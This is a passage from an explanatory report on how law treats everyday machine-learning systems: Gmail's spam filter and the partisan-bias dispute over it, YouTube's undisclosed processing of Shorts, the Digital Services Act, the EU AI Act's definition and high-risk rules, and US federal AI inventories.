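The CNIL came closest to examining the planning software when it looked at how Amazon used scanner data to schedule work, but it asked only whether scheduling required so much information about each person. A forecast of kettle sales contains no personal data about the people who pick the kettles, so the GDPR gives workers little basis for questioning it. California's law would let an inspector check whether a quota leaves time for breaks, but it does not cover whether the manager set the quota to make up for a forecast that was too low.

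The planning models would also be difficult for outsiders to examine. Salal Humair, a vice president at SCOT, said that staff can spend hundreds of hours answering a seller's question about why stock levels have changed. Amazon was developing ways to make the systems easier to explain, but the questions he described were about stock and came from sellers and other business partners.

An inspector could start examining workload without inspecting the models, by comparing each warehouse's weekly totals for forecast and actual orders, planned and actual staff, and injuries. If injuries rose in weeks when orders exceeded the forecast, even after accounting for other changes in busy weeks, such as the number of new recruits, the inspector would have a reason to examine the planning software. This check would need years of weekly totals, but it would not require Amazon to keep records of individual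 workers' pauses.

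## Spam filters and video processing: machine learning inside ordinary content services

Spam filters were an early everyday use of machine learning. If a filter sends a wanted message to the spam folder, the recipient may never learn that it arrived. In Pew's quiz, spam filters were the example people found hardest to recognise as AI, although European Commission guidelines give spam detection as an example of it. US agencies report e-mail sorting systems in groups rather than individually.

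Gmail's spam filter has drawn a federal complaint, a lawsuit and a regulator's warning, although it had not broken down. It came to public attention because the Republican Party objected to how it sorted fundraising e-mails.

### From labelled messages to a threshold

A learned spam filter uses messages that people have labelled as spam or as wanted, often by pressing a "report spam" button, to estimate how strongly each clue, such as a word, points to spam. Suppose the word "donate" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and in 20 of 1,000 wanted ones. The word is ten times as common in spam, so if half of all mail is spam, a message containing it has about a 91% chance of being spam.

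Now suppose the recipient has replied to this sender before. This is true of 5 in 1,000 spam messages and 300 in 1,000 wanted ones, so the clue is 60 times as common in wanted mail. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 10 to 60 that the message is spam, and the probability falls to 1/7, or about 14%.

This simple method, naive Bayes, treats the clues as independent. Larger filters combine many more clues, often with a neural network, and can also produce a score. The provider sets a threshold, and messages that score above it go to the spam folder. The following table uses invented figures for 10,000 messages, 4,000 of them spam.

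| Threshold | Spam that reaches the inbox | Wanted mail sent to spam | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 6 | 206 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 1 | 601 |

The lowest threshold produces the fewest errors but loses the most wanted mail. If losing one wanted message is as bad as receiving 20 pieces of spam, the three thresholds do as much harm as 1,240, 320 and 620 pieces of spam, so 0.90 is the best choice. If it is as bad as receiving 100, the highest threshold is best. Someone at the company has to decide how bad losing a wanted message is, because the labelled messages don't show this.

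Users can easily correct missed spam because they see it in their inbox. They seldom open the spam folder, so the filter gets fewer corrections when it puts wanted mail there.

A threshold can also turn a small difference in spam scores into a large difference in delivery. If one campaign's e-mails all score 0.88 and its rival's all score 0.92, a filter with a threshold of 0.90 delivers all of the first campaign's e-mails and none of the rival's.

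### The North Carolina State study

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), four computer scientists at North Carolina State University measured how the filters treated campaign e-mail before the 2020 US election. They opened 102 accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up to the mailing lists of 236 candidates for president, the Senate and the House. The accounts received 318,108 e-mails from July to November 2020.

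The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In these accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican e-mails to spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook sent most of both to spam, but more of the Democratic e-mails (95.8%) than the Republican ones (75.4%). Yahoo also filtered more Democratic mail, by 14.2 percentage points. The researchers wrote that Gmail marked "59.3% more" Republican e-mails as spam, and news reports have repeated the figure, but it is the gap in percentage points. Gmail was about eight times as likely to send a Republican e-mail to spam as a Democratic one.

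Campaigns write different e-mails, so the researchers also compared Republican and Democratic e-mails that were similar in features such as length, links and capital letters, and separately those that used similar words for particular topics. The gap on Gmail narrowed for some topics but stayed above 40 percentage points.

In the remaining accounts, the researchers tested whether users could change the result. They used four accounts per service for each kind of behaviour:

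| What the account holder did | Republican e-mail in Gmail's spam folder | Democratic e-mail in Gmail's spam folder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Moved everything from the inbox to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Moved everything from spam to the inbox | 5.3% | 0% |

Reading the e-mails made almost no difference to filtering on any service. Moving messages changed Gmail's filtering a lot but barely changed Outlook's. A Gmail user who wanted Republican e-mail could therefore get nearly all of it, but only by moving messages out of the spam folder.

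The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, included Google's reply in its decision, *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2023). Google objected that 34 accounts were very few for a service with 1.5 billion users. It also said the study had left out important signals, including whether senders had authenticated their mail and how other users had flagged the same messages.

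The objection about size is the weaker one. The untouched Gmail accounts gave very similar results, so more accounts of the same kind would probably not have changed the average much. The missing signals matter a great deal, because two e-mails with the same wording can deserve different scores if thousands of people have reported one of the senders. Matching the text cannot correct for that, so the study is good evidence of a large difference in treatment but poor evidence that party affiliation caused it.

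Iqbal and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to believe the companies had created the differences deliberately. They suggested that the filters might have learned from voters who marked certain campaign e-mails as spam. Those voters could have been reacting to careless mass mailing or to the party itself, and a filter trained on their reports would reflect either reaction even if no engineer intended it. The researchers called on e-mail services to audit their filters for such effects.

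### The complaint and the lawsuit

The Republican National Committee (RNC) and two other party committees cited the study in a complaint to the FEC in April 2022. They argued that Gmail's filter was an illegal corporate contribution to Democratic candidates, including Joe Biden. The FEC dismissed the complaint in January 2023. Under its precedents, a company that acts for genuine commercial reasons makes no contribution, even if a candidate benefits. The FEC found Google's commercial explanation credible, so it did not need to establish why Gmail had filtered more Republican mail.

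By then the RNC had also sued Google, alleging that Gmail had diverted its e-mails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. The trial judge, Daniel Calabretta, dismissed the suit in 2023 but called it a "close case". He found that the RNC had not adequately alleged bad faith and that a federal law protecting online services covered spam filtering (TechRadar's *Gmail does not discriminate against Republicans, judge rules*). After the RNC revised its claims, he ruled in July 2024 that this law did not give Google immunity, but he dismissed the case anyway (Law360's *Republicans’ UCL Suit Viable Against Google, But Fails On Merits*, 2024).

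The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), largely because filtering is a service that Google provides to Gmail users, and the RNC was not one of them. The court also thought that making Google owe senders a duty of care could discourage useful filtering. In *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, the law professor Goldman (2026) added that all spam filters are "biased", since their purpose is to treat some mail worse than the rest. That is true, but it doesn't help a user judge whether a particular filter discriminates on acceptable grounds.

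The courts decided whether the RNC's allegations, if true, would break the law, so they never had to examine Gmail's filter. The filter had by then received four years of attention from politicians, judges and the press, but neither the politicians nor the courts had inspected it.

### A blocklist and a letter

The dispute revived in the summer of 2025 over a much simpler technique. A Republican consulting firm said Gmail was putting a red warning on e-mails that linked to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, but not on those linking to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. On 28 August, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, warned Google's parent company in a letter that partisan filtering could break consumer protection law and lead to an investigation (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan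 Administration of Gmail*). Axios noted in *FTC chair warns Google not to discriminate against GOP email* (2025) that the letter did not announce one.

The warnings came at least partly from SURBL, a Dutch company that lists web domains found in unwanted or dangerous e-mail. Checking a link against such a list requires no machine learning. Barrabi (2025), in *Google scraps Gmail ‘blacklist’ that labeled GOP fundraiser emails ‘dangerous’*, reported that SURBL agreed on 20 August to remove WinRed from its list, and that Google stopped using the list. Google described the list as one of hundreds of signals and said its own protections worked better.

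SURBL's chief executive told Krebs on Security (2025) that WinRed's mail had been reaching spamtraps, unused addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited e-mail. A sender who reaches many of them has probably bought or harvested addresses. SURBL had an interest in defending its own list, but Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs separate spamtraps, also found that WinRed's e-mails hit them far more often than ActBlue's. This is good evidence that sending habits contributed to the warnings in 2025, though it cannot explain what Gmail did in 2020. Because SURBL's list flagged WinRed's domain, a campaign that wrote only to willing subscribers could have triggered the same warning by including a WinRed link.

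Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, researchers at the Universities of Iowa and Alabama, estimated that spam filtering cost Republican candidates $117 million over two periods in 2025 (Barrabi, 2026, *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*). Between 30 June and 15 September, first-time donations through WinRed were 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. A drop on all three services suggests a shared cause, such as a blocklist or WinRed's own mailing practices, and is hard to explain by political bias at Google alone. The dollar figure is less certain. It works out at about $820 for each of the 142,126 missing donations, so it depends heavily on how the researchers valued a lost donor.

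### A verified route to the inbox

From September 2022 to January 2023, Google ran a pilot programme that let political committees avoid the spam filter, and it began a lasting version on 8 September 2026. To join, a committee must register with an election authority and pass identity checks. It must also keep its spam rate below 0.3% over 14 days, according to *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026). A committee that sends a million e-mails in that time would reach the limit with 3,000 spam reports.

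Gmail can still filter messages from verified senders, as CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* points out, although headlines described the programme as a bypass. One Democratic strategist predicted a flood of unwanted mail through what he called a "VIP lane" for campaigns, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026).

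The new rule could help answer the question the courts left open. A spam rate is the share of a sender's messages that recipients manually mark as spam, and people rarely report a message that is already in the spam folder. A low rate can therefore mean that recipients want the mail or that they never saw it. Once more campaign mail reaches the inbox, the rates will better reflect what recipients think of it. Google could publish them by party, but a high rate still would not show whether recipients disliked the mailing practices or the politics.

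### YouTube's altered videos

Campaigns can at least measure how much of their mail reaches the inbox, but people who post on YouTube had to notice for themselves that the company was changing how some of their videos looked. Complaints about strange distortions in Shorts, YouTube's short videos, went back to at least June 2025, according to PPC Land. The musician Rick Beato noticed that a clip from one of his interviews looked filtered. Another YouTuber, Rhett Shull, disliked the heavy sharpening but worried more that his videos now looked AI-generated. He told viewers that this could "erode the trust I have with my audience", 80 Level reported.

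YouTube confirmed the changes on 20 August. Its liaison to creators, Rene Ritchie, wrote "No GenAI, no upscaling", and said YouTube was experimenting on selected Shorts with "traditional machine learning technology" to reduce blur and noise and improve clarity. He compared the processing to what a modern smartphone does while recording (Digital Camera World's *YouTube admits to applying AI processing*).

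The distinction Ritchie drew is real but narrow. Developers can train a model to remove noise by adding noise to clear pictures and adjusting the model until its output resembles the originals. The model can then estimate detail missing from a new video. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, also learn by removing noise, but they can produce an entirely new picture from noise alone. SiliconANGLE (2025) described YouTube's results as strikingly similar to the output of diffusion-based tools. That resemblance doesn't establish which method YouTube used, and Ritchie did not name a model that outsiders could check.

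Ritchie denied using generative AI, a narrower claim than denying any use of AI. Journalists drew opposite conclusions from his statement. Android Authority wrote that he had emphasised "this isn't AI", while Digital Camera World reported in its headline that YouTube had admitted to "AI processing". The second description is closer to ordinary technical usage, in which machine learning is a branch of AI.

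The argument about labels also distracted from the creators' main questions, which were whether YouTube had altered their videos and how to stop it. Android Authority reported that YouTube applied the changes automatically, without asking creators or letting them switch the feature off. Shull could not have learned from either label, "AI" or "machine learning", which of his Shorts had changed. The smartphone comparison leaves out that someone who films with a phone can look at the result before posting it, whereas YouTube altered the videos after creators had uploaded them.

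YouTube now requires creators to disclose when they use AI to edit or generate realistic content, and even minor edits such as beauty filters can lead to a label in the video's description. The published rule does not mention YouTube's own processing. A viewer who saw an unnaturally smooth face could reasonably have blamed the person who posted the video. Koskie (2025) noted in *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, a commentary on the case, that viewers did not know about the changes either.

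After weeks of criticism, Ritchie said YouTube was building an opt-out, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*. An opt-out helps only creators who know about the processing. But asking permission for every change would be impractical because YouTube routinely rescales and compresses uploads (Tubefilter, 2025), and conventional software can do that. YouTube could instead notify creators whenever processing is meant to change how a video looks, whatever technique it uses.

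### What the Digital Services Act covers

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act takes a similar approach. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission designated YouTube as one of these in 2023. The duties refer to "algorithmic systems", a term the Act does not limit to AI. YouTube therefore can't avoid the duties by calling a model traditional machine learning or by replacing it with hand-written rules.

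At least once a year, such a platform must assess the serious risks to society that arise from its service, including its algorithmic systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. The platform must also assess these risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. A model that sharpens guitar videos probably wouldn't have that impact, but YouTube would have more reason to assess it if it distorted faces in election footage. The Act suggests measures such as prominently marking manipulated images that could pass as authentic, and this too applies whether or not anyone used AI.

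An independent organisation must audit the platform's compliance every year, at the platform's expense. The platform must publish the report but may remove confidential information. The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors judge whether the platform has met its legal duties and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A platform can therefore receive a positive opinion on its risk assessment while very little is public about any one background system. Iqbal and colleagues, by contrast, published results for three specific filters but had no right to see the data that might have explained them.

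The Act provides such a right for large platforms. Regulators can require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithmic systems, and approved researchers can request internal data to study the risks the Act covers. A researcher could ask for original and processed copies of a sample of Shorts, but would have to connect the request to one of those risks, and annoyance at over-sharpening would not be enough.

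Gmail falls outside all these duties because the Act's definition of an online platform covers services that spread information to the public, and e-mail goes to recipients the sender chooses. Public platforms must normally give reasons for removing a user's post and state whether they used automated means, but the Act exempts them if the post is deceptive, high-volume commercial content. This exception is sensible when the sender is a criminal who would use the explanation to get past the filter, but less helpful to a legitimate sender whom the filter has mistaken for one. European researchers who wanted to repeat the North Carolina study on Gmail would have no right to Google's data under these provisions, but they could still open accounts, subscribe to mailing lists and count what arrived in the spam folder.

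## The EU AI Act: which working systems its definition leaves out

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system, whereas the Digital Services Act covers "algorithmic systems" of any kind. Most of the AI Act's detailed duties apply only to uses on a high-risk list, and a system already in service when those duties begin can stay exempt. Any of these limits can exclude software that people rely on every day.

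### The definition's seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) of the Act into seven elements. An AI system:

- runs on machines
- has some independence from human involvement
- may adapt after people start using it
- has explicit or implicit objectives
- infers from its input how to generate outputs
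- produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions
- can influence physical or virtual environments through those outputs.

Most of these elements exclude very little, because almost all software runs on a machine and has an objective, and the word "may" makes adaptation optional. The ability to infer separates AI from other software. According to recital 12, part of the Act's introductory text, developers can build this ability through machine learning or through logic- and knowledge-based methods. But software that only carries out rules people wrote does not qualify, so Knight's router would almost certainly have fallen outside the definition.

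Paragraphs 33 and 34 of the guidelines give everyday examples of AI, such as a spam filter trained on labelled e-mails and a fraud detector trained on labelled transactions.

The Commission first published the guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted the final text that July. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission will update them as new questions arise, according to *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (European Commission, 2025).

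### Old methods and learned shortcuts

Paragraphs 40 to 51 cover software that the Commission places outside the definition, including some that can infer "in a narrow manner". It falls into four groups:

| Group | One of the Commission's examples | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to optimisation | A learned model that helps allocate satellite bandwidth | It improves computation, not decision-making |
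| Basic data processing | A database search for last month's customers | It follows fixed instructions |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches through possible moves | It applies predefined rules without learning from data |
| Simple prediction | A shop's sales forecast based on past averages | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

The chess program uses minimax, a method that looks several moves ahead and assumes the opponent will choose the best reply. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, also relied mainly on search, so it might not be an AI system under EU law. The guidelines are not entirely consistent, because paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a system AI.

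In paragraph 42, which belongs to the group on optimisation, the European Commission suggests that a system may be only basic data processing if it "has been used in consolidated manner for many years". This comes close to writing the AI effect into legal guidance, because the longer a technique has been in ordinary use, the less likely it is to count as AI.

Long use does not by itself show that a system falls outside the definition. The Commission says it "could be" an indication, and mentions it only when discussing optimisation. Paragraph 33 treats learned spam filters as AI, although they have been in ordinary use for decades.

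The same paragraph excludes learned models that speed up optimisation. Suppose a program must order a van's ten stops, and a model trained on old routes narrows the 3,628,800 possible orders to 1,000 promising ones. The program measures all 1,000 and chooses the shortest. If the model selects poor candidates, the van may drive a little further, but the program still calculates each route's length in the usual way. Excluding such a model is reasonable because an inspector can check the result without examining the model.

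The satellite example is harder to defend. A learned model predicts how much data each region will need, and the system allocates power and bandwidth to the satellite's transponders, which relay signals. Suppose the satellite can carry 100 units of traffic, and the system allocates 70 to one region and 30 to another because the model predicts that demand. If both regions need 50, the second is 20 units short. The model's mistake affects who gets a good connection as well as how quickly the computer finishes.

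The Commission answers that such models perform about as well as established methods. An older method might have made the same mistake, but that doesn't show that the new one involves no learning. The explanation also conflicts with paragraph 46, under which basic data processing involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Training a bandwidth model involves learning, so the model can't be basic data processing in that sense.

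### Forecasts too simple to count

Paragraphs 49 to 51 exclude predictions that a very simple rule could match. If a shop sold 8, 12, 10, 9, 11, 14 and 6 loaves over the past seven days, a program can use the average, 10, as tomorrow's forecast. The Commission's examples include forecasting a store's demand and predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. It describes these forecasts as baselines, which developers use to test whether a more complex model is worth having.

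By this standard, the simplest forecasting methods a warehouse could use are not AI, but the neural networks Amazon later adopted for the same job very probably are.

Another problem is that the wording refers to a system's performance, not its design. Read literally, it excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", including a neural network that does no better than an average. Suppose a bakery's sales are steady for most of the year, and the network and the average both mispredict them by about two loaves a day. In December the network is still wrong by two, but the average is wrong by fifteen. The network would be outside the definition in June and inside it in December, although nobody had changed it. The Commission probably meant to exclude only the baselines themselves, and a court would have good reason to read the paragraph that way.

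### The Irish objections and the case for the guidelines

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected the day after the first version appeared. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) contains three criticisms, and the passages it quotes are still in the final text.

The Commission mentions logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method that combines weighted facts into a probability, as an established method in its paragraph on optimisation. ICCL argues that this excludes the method from the definition of AI only where it helps with optimisation. On this reading, if an agency used logistic regression to decide who qualifies for public benefits, it would count as AI because it would be shaping a decision about people. ICCL bases this on paragraph 45, where the Commission distinguishes between improving computational performance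 and adjusting a decision-making model.

ICCL also found that the Commission contradicts the Act itself. Recital 12 says inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", so any one of the three should be enough. The Commission nevertheless writes that some models can infer without going beyond basic data processing. ICCL called it "bizarre" to consider how long a system has been in use, or to exclude a method because of its performance when it technically relies on machine learning.

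One argument for the guidelines is that the Act requires a line between AI and simpler traditional software, as Recital 12 sets out. A rule that covered everything fitted to data would include a shopkeeper's average, which hardly needs a special law because anyone can check it by hand. Long use can also give engineers time to learn how a method fails. The Commission tells readers not to apply the definition mechanically, which leaves room for ICCL's reading of logistic regression.

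This defence is much stronger for excluding simple systems than for excluding old ones. An inspector can read a simple formula whatever its age, but a complicated model does not become easier to inspect after ten years. Nor does long use show that anyone has measured a system's effects, such as the traffic a navigation app sends down residential streets. ICCL is also right that the text conflicts with the recital, and a court would follow the Act over the guidelines.

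The dispute matters most where a simple method is used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. If logistic regression fell outside the definition, a lender could avoid the Act's high-risk duties by choosing it over a neural network, even if the lender would refuse the same applicants with either.

*Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025) argues that the definition mainly establishes which systems regulators have authority over, and gives them little help deciding what to examine. It proposes examining three parts that every AI product has: its decision model, its data and its interface. An inspector could ask about those parts regardless of how old or fashionable the technique is.

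### The high-risk list

Companies whose systems meet the definition often have few obligations under the Act. The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements, which is slightly too strong because Article 4 requires companies that provide or use AI systems to support their staff's understanding of AI. But the Act's bans cover only certain practices, its transparency rules cover only certain kinds of system, and its detailed duties on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and reporting serious incidents apply only to high-risk systems.

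A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs safety approval under EU law, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers only specific uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are also non-binding, describe the list as exhaustive, though the Commission can add uses under conditions set out in the Act.

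A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider, usually the developer, intends for it. A provider cannot rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its advertising. Adding a human reviewer does not change the system's purpose. If a company divides one high-risk system into several harmless-looking modules, they still count as one system under the draft guidelines.

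A system with a listed use can still be exempt if it performs only a minor task, such as turning attendance records into a monthly report without scoring anyone. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception. The provider assesses its own system, and must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database.

### Protecting the pipe or running it efficiently

For most systems in ordinary infrastructure, the relevant part of the Act's high-risk list is critical infrastructure, which covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system used there is high-risk only if it is a safety component. In the draft guidelines, this means it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that could injure people or damage property.

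The Act's definition covers, for example, a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre, an AI system that adjusts traffic lights, and AI that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges. It leaves out software that predicts the load on the network and AI that only analyses traffic flow. By the same reasoning, it would leave out a navigation app that directs a driver onto a collapsed bridge, because the app's purpose is to find a route.

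The examples on electricity show how narrow this test is. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page based on the draft, describes an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. A wrong forecast could mislead the operator and electricity traders, affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply. The Commission still leaves the system out because it sees no direct link to potential harm.

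Other examples of high-risk and excluded systems are hard to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. If it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, the Commission excludes it for lacking a direct safety function. Many operators would use one system for both purposes.

The draft guidelines also limit this category to systems used by organisations that an EU country has officially designated as critical entities. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the same AI system falls outside the category when an undesignated organisation uses it. A supplier may not know which of its customers are designated, since customers don't have to disclose it and can simply demand a system that meets the high-risk standards.

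*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says a system can qualify as a safety component either because its purpose is to reduce a danger or because its failure would create one. There was an argument for including the second, broader test, since it would bring in systems that nobody designed for safety, and infrastructure often causes harm through such systems. But the draft's chapter on critical infrastructure concentrates on the protective function. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law signed on 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, says the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. Its introductory text links a safety function to the provider's intended purpose and leaves out systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience.

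Components used only for cybersecurity also do not count as safety components. The European Commission's examples include AI that detects unauthorised access to accounts or suspicious e-mail addresses. These systems protect data and networks from attackers, whereas a safety component protects people and property from physical harm.

Cloudflare's outage shows a drawback of this distinction. The draft guidelines count content delivery networks as digital infrastructure, and the Act's explanation of the category mentions disruption to social and economic life as well as danger to health. A failure around a cybersecurity model caused that kind of disruption, but the model would still not be a safety component even if an EU country had designated Cloudflare as critical. EU law requires content delivery networks to report such failures whatever the cause, but this rule applies only after they happen.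 The AI Act's high-risk duties, had they applied, would have required checks beforehand.

### The legacy exemption and its moving date

The legacy exemption in Article 111(2) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

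The Act originally set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, when the duties for Annex III uses were due to begin. The Digital Omnibus postponed those duties, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

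The cut-off moved as well:

| | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Exemption cut-off for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Exemption cut-off for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |

Some official documents still give the old cut-off for the exemption. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission announced the later starting dates but kept 2 August 2026 as the cut-off. Lawyers writing about the change agree that the new date applies. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the date for existing systems has been adjusted to the new deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the exemption depends on whether at least one unit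 of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the duties began.

If the cut-off had stayed where it was, a system launched in 2027 would have had to comply that December. Now it can remain exempt, so the delay has extended the exemption to another 16 months of new Annex III systems. A logistics company that puts an AI shift scheduler into service in November 2027 can keep using it under the exemption, while a competitor that launches a newly designed one in January 2028 has to meet the high-risk requirements. If the supplier sold a single unit before the cut-off, identical units sold later can apparently be exempt too.

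Legislators have a fair reason for such exemptions. A company that bought a system lawfully could otherwise face high costs for documenting or replacing it, and some suppliers may no longer exist. But the exemptions cover the systems that have been in use the longest, which people are therefore most likely to take for granted.

It also gives owners a reason to avoid redesigning an old system, even when a redesign would make it safer. Article 111(2) is less clear about retraining. ESMA tells trading firms to consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component, but the Article refers to changes in design. A provider could argue that a model retrained every week still has its original design, even if its decisions were very different after two years.

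### Five systems, filter by filter

The table shows how the definition, the list, the safety test and the exemption apply to five kinds of system from earlier sections. The task allocator, which assigns jobs to warehouse workers, is hypothetical. The accounts of Amazon's software don't establish that the company uses one like it.

| System | Is it an AI system? | Is the use on the list? | Is it a safety component? | Does the legacy exemption matter? | High-risk duties? |
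|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot scoring | Yes, if it uses a trained model | Only possibly, as digital infrastructure | No, it serves cybersecurity | No | No |
| Trading algorithm | Yes if trained, no if it follows fixed rules | No | No | No | No |
| Navigation service | Probably, for learned travel times; less clear for route search | Only possibly, as road traffic | No, it informs drivers | No | No |
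| Warehouse task allocation | Yes, if trained | Yes, if it uses workers' behaviour or personal traits | Not required for employment uses | Yes, for systems in service before 2 December 2027 | Yes, if new or significantly redesigned and based on behaviour or traits |
| Spam filter | Yes, if trained | No | No | No | No |

The spam filter is the clearest AI system in the table, because the Commission uses it as an example, yet it has no high-risk duties. The dispute over the definition also makes no difference to those duties for bot scoring, trading and navigation. The list and the safety test would leave out Cloudflare's model and Google's travel-time network even if everyone agreed they were AI.

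A lawyer could stretch the guidelines to argue that Google's travel-time network is excluded. The network supplies travel times to a conventional route search, so the lawyer could compare it with the learned aids to optimisation that paragraph 42 excludes. The comparison is weak because the app also shows the driver a predicted arrival time, and that prediction does more than speed up a calculation.

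Annex III of the Act lists AI as high-risk if it assigns tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, or if it monitors and evaluates their performance. In a warehouse, the European Commission would generally not treat a trained model as high-risk if it gives each job to the nearest available worker, because location and availability are neutral facts about the job. A model that gives the best-paid jobs to the people who picked fastest last month is high-risk, because it uses their behaviour.

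Whether a system counts as high-risk can also depend on who receives its information. The European Commission's *Employment*, another page based on the draft, treats an AI shift scheduler as high-risk if it ranks workers by punctuality and how often they decline shifts. The page excludes a parcel-tracking system that reports labelling mistakes only to the employee in charge of fixing them. According to the draft guidelines, AI that helps workers by flagging possible errors is outside the high-risk category if nobody else at the company sees the flags. An AI version of Amazon's "Stow Machine Gun" alert might fall outside it too if it warned only the person holding the scanner, but not if it also kept a record for a supervisor.

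The actual alert only applied a fixed time limit, a rule written entirely by people, so it would very probably fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, whether or not its use was on the list. An employer could also write a fixed rule that gave the best-paid jobs to everyone who had picked more than 100 items an hour. This rule would use the same records as the trained model and could favour the same workers. The AI Act would not apply to the rule, but the GDPR would apply to both the rule and the model.

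## United States inventories: everyday products left out, and California's count of zero

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which covers how US federal agencies use and buy AI, excludes "any common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". The EU's definition, by contrast, leaves out software that the European Commission does not regard as AI.

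Without the exclusion for everyday products, the inventories would include most modern software, because federal agencies use a very wide definition of AI from a 2018 defence act. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, describes it as broad enough to capture nearly any intelligent system. The definition consists of five overlapping descriptions, including one of systems that learn from data and another of systems "designed to act rationally", which reach their goals by means such as planning. A route planner without machine learning could arguably fit the latter, and the definition makes no exception for simple or long-established methods.

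The law does not explain what makes a product common. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, gave a test in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). An agency should ask whether the product is widely available to the public, rather than specialised or customised for government, and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably meet both conditions, but a product that people use mainly for its AI would probably fail the second.

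Software companies keep adding AI to office products, so a product can meet the test when an agency buys it and fail a year later. M-25-22's rules for buying AI apply to new purchases and contract renewals from about six months after its publication. An agency therefore has a reason to repeat the test at renewal, but not when an update arrives between renewals.

### Purpose or availability

Federal agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI uses since 2020. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) objected to guidance, then in force, that told agencies to leave out AI embedded in common commercial products. It argued that availability was the wrong test, particularly in law enforcement. The exclusion might cover facial recognition and number-plate readers, which private companies widely use and anyone can buy, or a predictive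 model that police build in Microsoft Excel.

The committee wanted the exclusion to stop applying when a law enforcement use could affect someone's rights or safety, so that listing would depend on the agency's purpose, even for products on general sale. It conceded that agencies had little reason to list Microsoft Office or iPhones when they used them as most businesses do. That is sensible, because listing every word processor would make the inventory very long and facial recognition harder to find in it.

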